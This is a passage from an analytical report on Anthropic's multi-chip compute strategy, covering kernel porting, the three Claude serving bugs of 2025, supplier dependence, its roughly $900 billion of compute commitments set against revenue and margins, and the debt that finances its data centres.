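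Finally, a customer that can buy chips elsewhere should get better terms. Nvidia has room to lower its prices, since its gross margin is usually about 75%, according to Patel and colleagues. Liang (2026), in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power*, sees Anthropic's approach as a threat to those prices. The clearest concessions have come from AMD, which needs large customers. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* reports that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside its chip deal.

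Anthropic has limited bargaining power while compute is scarce. Although it can use four kinds of chip, it still had to pay SpaceX far more than it pays under its long-term contracts.

### The engineering cost

Each kind of chip needs its own kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on it. Most AI developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and on the tools others have built around it. On Trainium, Anthropic runs its own inference engine and writes all its own kernels, according to Patel and colleagues. Meta has a similar problem. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* that Meta runs Nvidia, AMD and in-house chips to reduce costs and avoid lock-in, but must overcome a long history of Nvidia-specific work.

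AI is making this work much faster. During the roadshow for its share listing, Anthropic told investors that Claude Mythos Preview had taken about three days to get one of its models processing prompts on AMD's MI355X, a job that would normally take 6 to 12 months. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) also reports that Claude wrote or ported nearly all the kernels. Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) points to a footnote that limits the result to prompt processing. The three days did not cover training, the rest of inference or full performance tuning, so comparing them with the time needed for a complete port would overstate the saving.

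Anthropic has ordered the MI355X's successor, the MI455X. The new chip has a completely different instruction set and needs different kernels (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026, *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*). Much of the AMD code will therefore need rewriting, although Claude can presumably do much of that too. AMD has agreed to work with Anthropic for several years on using Claude to improve software for its GPUs.

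Even with faster programming, it is still difficult to spread a large training run over several kinds of chip. In a conventional run, the chips work in step and regularly combine their results, so the slowest chip or connection limits the speed of the whole run. Distance already slows communication within a single chip family. On the larger Trainium2 systems, the network between groups of 64 chips is 25.6 times slower than the links inside a group, according to Patel and colleagues. A second kind of chip would add differences in speed, memory and number formats, and would often be in another data centre. Reinforcement learning is easier to split between kinds of chip, because one set of chips can generate attempts while another updates the model.

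Anthropic's largest training run is therefore limited by its largest connected pool of a single kind of chip, which is much smaller than its total fleet. This probably mattered little for most of its 2026 models, because a tenth of the fleet would have been enough to train them.

### The three bugs of 2025

A model also has to behave the same way on every chip, and Claude did not always do so in August and early September 2025. Users complained of poor answers, and Anthropic traced these to three overlapping bugs, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the causes and collects reactions from other engineers.

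| Bug | Cause | Requests affected | Specific to one kind of chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Anthropic's system sent some requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a context window of 1 million tokens | About 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | No |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on TPU servers caused errors as the model chose tokens | Some Opus 4 and 4.1 requests, 25–28 August; some Sonnet 4 requests, 25 August to 2 September; share not stated | Yes, TPU |
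| Faulty token selection | A hidden bug in the compiler that prepares code for TPUs affected "approximate top-k", a quick way of finding the likeliest next tokens | Some Haiku 3.5 requests for almost two weeks; share not stated | Yes, TPU |

The bug with the largest reported effect was unrelated to mixed hardware and could have happened on a fleet of identical chips. It grew from 0.8% to 16% after 29 August, when Anthropic changed how it balanced traffic between servers. The other two bugs were specific to TPUs, but a company that used only TPUs could also have had them, and they could have affected all of its traffic. At Anthropic, they did not affect requests served on Trainium or Nvidia chips.

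Mixed hardware made the faults harder to find. The symptoms differed between platforms, and Anthropic said the resulting mix of reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic announced on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September that it had identified all the causes and put mitigations in place, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, questioned whether the flexibility was worth slower development and a worse customer experience. Another commenter, Mike Hearn, blamed a lack of basic automated tests, which would be a problem on any hardware. Both criticisms have some force, since every additional platform gives Anthropic more combinations to test.

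People sometimes confuse these bugs with a different complaint, that Anthropic bought too little compute. In a LinkedIn post quoted by InfoQ, Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged that the company also had capacity problems that summer, but Anthropic said that heavy demand caused none of the three bugs. A shortage of compute depends on how much a company ordered and how early. Anthropic could just as easily have bought too little of one kind of chip, and being able to use several made the shortage easier to fix.

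### Is the independence real?

Anthropic is only partly independent of any single supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. They may serve themselves first, and Anthropic warns in the S-1 that they may also learn about its operations and compute needs and use that knowledge against it. Suppliers also help pay for its expansion. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

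Amazon and Anthropic depend on each other. Ontiveros and colleagues expected Anthropic to use far more Trainium2 chips than Amazon would, and described Anthropic as heavily involved in designing later generations. Amazon would struggle to find another customer of that size for campuses it built around Anthropic's needs. This mutual dependence makes a sudden break unlikely, but also makes it harder for Anthropic to leave. If Amazon withdrew its capacity, which is something like half of Anthropic's fleet, no other supplier could replace it quickly. Having several suppliers gives Anthropic more choice over its next contract, but no backup for the compute it already uses.

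There is much less variety further up the supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes all four families of chip. Trainium3, Nvidia's Vera Rubin and part of AMD's MI450 series share one of its production processes, and Patel and colleagues reported that defects in that process were falling more slowly than expected. The chips also compete for high-bandwidth memory from the same few makers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Shan and colleagues believe AMD dropped a planned second tier of memory from the MI455X because memory is so scarce. A shortage at TSMC or the memory makers would affect all of Anthropic's suppliers at once.

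Several of these chips also depend on Broadcom, which helps Google develop the TPU and supplies the switches that connect the GPUs in AMD's new racks. 22V Research expects Broadcom's custom chips to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade, with Nvidia's share peaking in 2027. If so, Anthropic would depend more on Broadcom than it did on Amazon's Trainium in 2025. Trainium will not be entirely separate from Nvidia either, because Amazon plans a version of Trainium4 that uses Nvidia's technology for linking chips.

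### OpenAI's diversification and Anthropic's own chip

OpenAI is now diversifying too. It has signed for 6 GW of AMD's GPUs, with warrants that could give it up to 10% of AMD's shares, and Fierce Network reports that by July 2026 it had been testing models on AMD's new racks for three months. It has also signed up for Trainium and for custom chips developed with Broadcom. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* notes that it serves some customers on Cerebras chips. This suggests that, for a company of this size, the benefits of using several kinds of chip outweigh the extra engineering work. It also means that Anthropic now has to compete with OpenAI for chips it once had largely to itself.

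AMD may not relieve the pressure on time. Shan and colleagues describe a slow start to production of AMD's new racks and reliability problems in the connections between chips. They also think AMD gives its programmers too few GPUs for testing, which slows improvements to its software.

Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it plans to develop its own chip, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) describes an inference chip that Anthropic is designing with a partner, and relays reports that Samsung will manufacture it. If those reports are right, the chip would give Anthropic its first significant source of compute that doesn't rely on chips made by TSMC. It would also be a fifth platform on which Claude has to give the same answers.

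## Does Anthropic's revenue growth justify the spending?

Anthropic can probably afford what it owes for compute until the autumn of 2027, even if its growth nearly stops. Later payments are much larger and make sense only if revenue roughly triples by 2028, as Anthropic projects. Serving customers earns a very high margin, but most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and training. Its compute contracts also run for years or decades, while many of its customers can leave at short notice.

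### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

The S-1 amendment of 10 November 2026 put Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes gives the timing, which works out as follows:

- $70.7 billion in the year from 30 September 2026
- $380.9 billion from then until the end of 2030, for a total of $451.6 billion by that date
- about $449 billion from 2031 to 2045

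Anthropic may never have to pay some of this money. According to the amendment of 2 November, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total comes from agreements that either allow termination or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a building. The remaining $682 billion or so is firmer. According to Cape Fear Advisors, only $4.3 billion of the conditional money is due by September 2027, so nearly all of the first year's bill is firm.

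Anthropic's firmest commitment is to pay three cloud companies at least $276 billion: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this whether or not it uses the capacity, but Sean notes that it pays only as the capacity arrives.

Other reports gave lower totals, mainly because they counted different things. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* covered less than a year of deals, and Parekh cited $530 billion of data centre leases. Forlini derived a total of $542 to $567 billion from the first version of the S-1. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion for cloud purchases alone and up to $750 billion with chip leases. The November totals include all purchases and leases, even leases that have not begun. They leave out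 the $150 to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

### Revenue so far

According to Parekh, Anthropic's run-rate revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) grew from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by late July 2026. The quarterly accounts show the same surge, followed by a slowdown.

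| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | – | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure cost | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.42 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | –$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |

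Growth was probably slowest late in the third quarter. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts the $65 billion run rate to about $5.4 billion a month. If Anthropic earned that much in July, it averaged only about $5.8 billion a month in August and September.

The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million came mainly from two costs, according to the filing described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One was $5 billion of short-term compute, about half of the quarter's compute bill. The other was a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, in line with the July forecast in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026).

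Most of the short-term compute probably came from SpaceX, which earned $5 billion that quarter from a single customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If this compute cost twice as much as long-term supply, Anthropic paid an extra $2.5 billion for it. At long-term prices, each dollar spent on compute would have brought in about $2.30 of revenue, more than in the second quarter. So the fall from $2.08 to $1.72 is not good evidence that demand for Claude weakened.

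*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the quarter's revenue growth. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but nearly all of it reflected the rising value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares, so the loss has little bearing on whether the company can pay for compute.

### The Louisiana example

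Hut 8's campus in Louisiana illustrates the argument for building quickly. It will supply 245 MW of usable compute from 2027. Parekh reports estimates from investors and analysts that the campus could earn $1.3 billion a month if Anthropic used all of that compute to serve customers. Leasing the chips from a cloud provider at long-term rates would cost roughly $200 million a month.

- Margin: ($1.3 billion – $0.2 billion) ÷ $1.3 billion = 85%
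- Revenue: $1.3 billion × 12 ÷ 245 MW = about $64 million per megawatt a year
- Cost: $0.2 billion × 12 ÷ 245 MW = about $10 million per megawatt a year

A cloud provider's price normally includes the building. WBRZ's *Major AI company coming to West Feliciana data center* (2025) put the site's lease at $7 billion over 15 years, or $39 million a month. If this price does not include the building, adding the lease would lower the margin only slightly, to 82%.

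Patel gives lower figures. In August he said that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, against a compute cost of $10 to $15 million, which gives a margin of 70 to 80%. Later in the same interview he put current revenue for the leading labs at $30 to $40 million per megawatt, which gives a margin of 50 to 75%.

Anthropic's accounts support the higher margin. According to Kahn, serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. That is also a margin of 85%, far better than outsiders had assumed. When Patel forecast Anthropic's compute needs in March, he allowed $40 billion of compute for every $60 billion of new revenue, a margin of only a third.

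### Why the whole company earns about $2 per dollar of compute

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on inference in the first half, only 27% of its compute bill. Most of the rest went to research and training, which bring in no revenue directly, so the company's revenue was $1.83 per dollar of total compute spending, compared with $6.80 per dollar spent on inference.

Patel estimates that AI labs have used about 50% of their compute for research, 10% for developing the final models and 40% for inference. That larger inference share explains most of the gap between his revenue figures and those implied by the accounts. If Anthropic had spent 40% of its first-half bill on inference, it would have earned about $4.60 per dollar of inference spending, or $46 to $69 million per megawatt at Patel's costs. His figure of $50 million per megawatt is within that range.

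The 85% margin is therefore a good guide to what one more data centre could earn from inference, but not to Anthropic's profits. If Anthropic stopped training, it couldn't keep that margin for long, because rivals would catch up and prices would fall. Patel expects inference's share of compute to shrink, because the labs would rather spend their profits on better models than pay them out.

### Testing the commitments against revenue

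To estimate the revenue these commitments would need to produce, we can assume that Anthropic pays the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 evenly over the four and a quarter years, makes no further commitments, and earns as much revenue per dollar of compute as in the second quarter of 2026, when it made a profit.

- $451.6 billion ÷ 4.25 = about $106 billion a year
- $106 billion × 2.08 = about $221 billion a year

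Parekh reports that Anthropic projects revenue of about $190 to $200 billion for 2028, which is 10 to 14% less. That would give Anthropic about $1.80 to $1.90 of revenue per dollar spent on compute, which is between its second- and third-quarter results. The commitments and the projection are thus roughly consistent.

Projected revenue is lower relative to payments if the payments rise over time. They would average $117 billion a year after September 2027, so the 2028 projection would bring in only $1.62 to $1.71 of revenue per dollar of payments, slightly less than in the third quarter of 2026. To meet that projection, Anthropic's revenue would need to grow by about 15% a quarter. That is much slower than its recent growth, but it would have to last for almost two years.

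Cape Fear Advisors calculated Anthropic's revenue for the next four quarters under two growth assumptions. If revenue keeps growing at 47% a quarter, it will total $193.6 billion, 2.7 times the $70.7 billion due that year. If the growth rate instead keeps falling by about two-thirds each quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters, revenue will total $81.7 billion and level off at about $84 billion a year.

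Anthropic could survive the slower path for some time. Its costs, excluding compute, stock-based pay and donations, were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter. If those costs stayed at that level, Anthropic would fall short by about $8 billion in the first year and about $52 billion a year after that, for a total of roughly $177 billion by the end of 2030.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) then offered 801 million new shares at $70 or more, worth at least $56 billion before fees. Together, they would just about cover the shortfall, but Anthropic would enter 2031 with little money left and about $449 billion still to pay. Leaving some of the conditional agreements would help.

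### Could revenue fall short?

Today's margins are partly due to a shortage of compute, which keeps AI prices higher. If Anthropic had to halve its prices and usage did not rise, its margin on inference would fall only from 85% to 70%. But revenue per dollar of total compute would fall from $2.08 to $1.04, leaving too little to cover salaries and other costs. Compute would presumably also get cheaper once the shortage ended, but Anthropic would not benefit fully because of its long-term contracts. Lower prices might also attract enough extra usage to make up the difference, as they have so far.

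Some customers already object to the cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) relays an AI consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and quotes a chief executive who expects companies to switch to cheaper models. They could do so quickly, since about 80% of first-half revenue came from business customers who pay by usage, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and that it is offering discounts to customers who commit for several years.

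So far, though, customers have stayed and spent more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Revenue is also fairly widely spread. According to Sacra, the five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10%.

Commentators disagree about how long the slowdown will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames it on a period when Claude compared poorly with OpenAI's models. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Patel sees a risk that could last longer, because labs are holding back their best models for safety reasons, which gives competitors time to catch up. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline over time.

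Another worry is that Anthropic's main suppliers are also its investors and customers, so some of the money may just be circulating among them. But Anthropic mostly isn't using its suppliers' investments to pay its compute bills, which is when this would matter most. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The suppliers' support matters more for data centres that haven't been built yet.

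OpenAI has also challenged the revenue figures, saying that Anthropic's accounting is responsible for about $8 billion of its $30 billion run rate. When Anthropic sells through another company's cloud, it books the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost, while OpenAI has booked only its own share of such sales. OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's reported revenue, and therefore its revenue per dollar of compute, by perhaps a quarter. It would not change Anthropic's profit or cash, because it would reduce costs by the same amount as revenue.

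### Was Anthropic too cautious?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring. It loses customers to competitors if it buys too little, and may be unable to pay if it buys too much. EconoTimes reports that Amodei plans for growth near the 10th percentile, a level he expects to beat about nine times in ten. In an interview that month, quoted by Fortune (2026), he said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre.

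Critics thought this caution had left Anthropic short of compute. In March 2026 Patel described Amodei's argument that buying too much could bankrupt the company if revenue took off later than expected. Patel replied that Anthropic now had to buy late, from providers it would once have avoided, and at higher prices. He had seen AI labs pay up to $2.40 an hour for H100s that cost their owners about $1.40. OpenAI made a similar criticism.

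The third-quarter results partly support the critics, since short-term compute may have cost Anthropic an extra $2.5 billion in three months. But Anthropic's caution was reasonable given what it knew in 2025. Another 2 GW would have cost $20 to $30 billion a year, two to three times its run-rate revenue at the end of 2025. OpenAI took a bolder approach, and Patel said that for about four months suppliers refused to sign deals with it because it didn't have the money. They changed their minds only after it raised more.

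Anthropic is much less cautious now. Its spending commitments are about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, although it has up to 19 years to pay them.

### Will lenders finance the build-out?

Anthropic's suppliers have to borrow heavily to build much of this capacity. In August 2026 Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's data centres and chips, and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's growth. Lenders had arranged much of this debt early in the year, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

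About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $15.2 billion pays for the five data centres that Fluidstack will rent, including $3.25 billion for the Louisiana campus. Google gives lenders some protection if Fluidstack fails to pay.

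Interest rates suggest how lenders see Anthropic. Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%. Epoch AI notes that the lenders without this support are also repaid last, so the support explains only part of the difference. Lenders were willing to take some risk on Anthropic itself, but that $4.5 billion is only about 9% of the total, and the rest is partly a bet on Broadcom and Google.

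Conditions may have worsened since August. Anthropic warns in its amended S-1 that capacity could arrive late or not at all if its suppliers can't get financing or if that financing becomes more expensive. In late October SpaceX's Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX's existing chips are worth more if its competitors can't build. If he is right, Anthropic may have to keep renting expensive short-term compute for longer than it planned.
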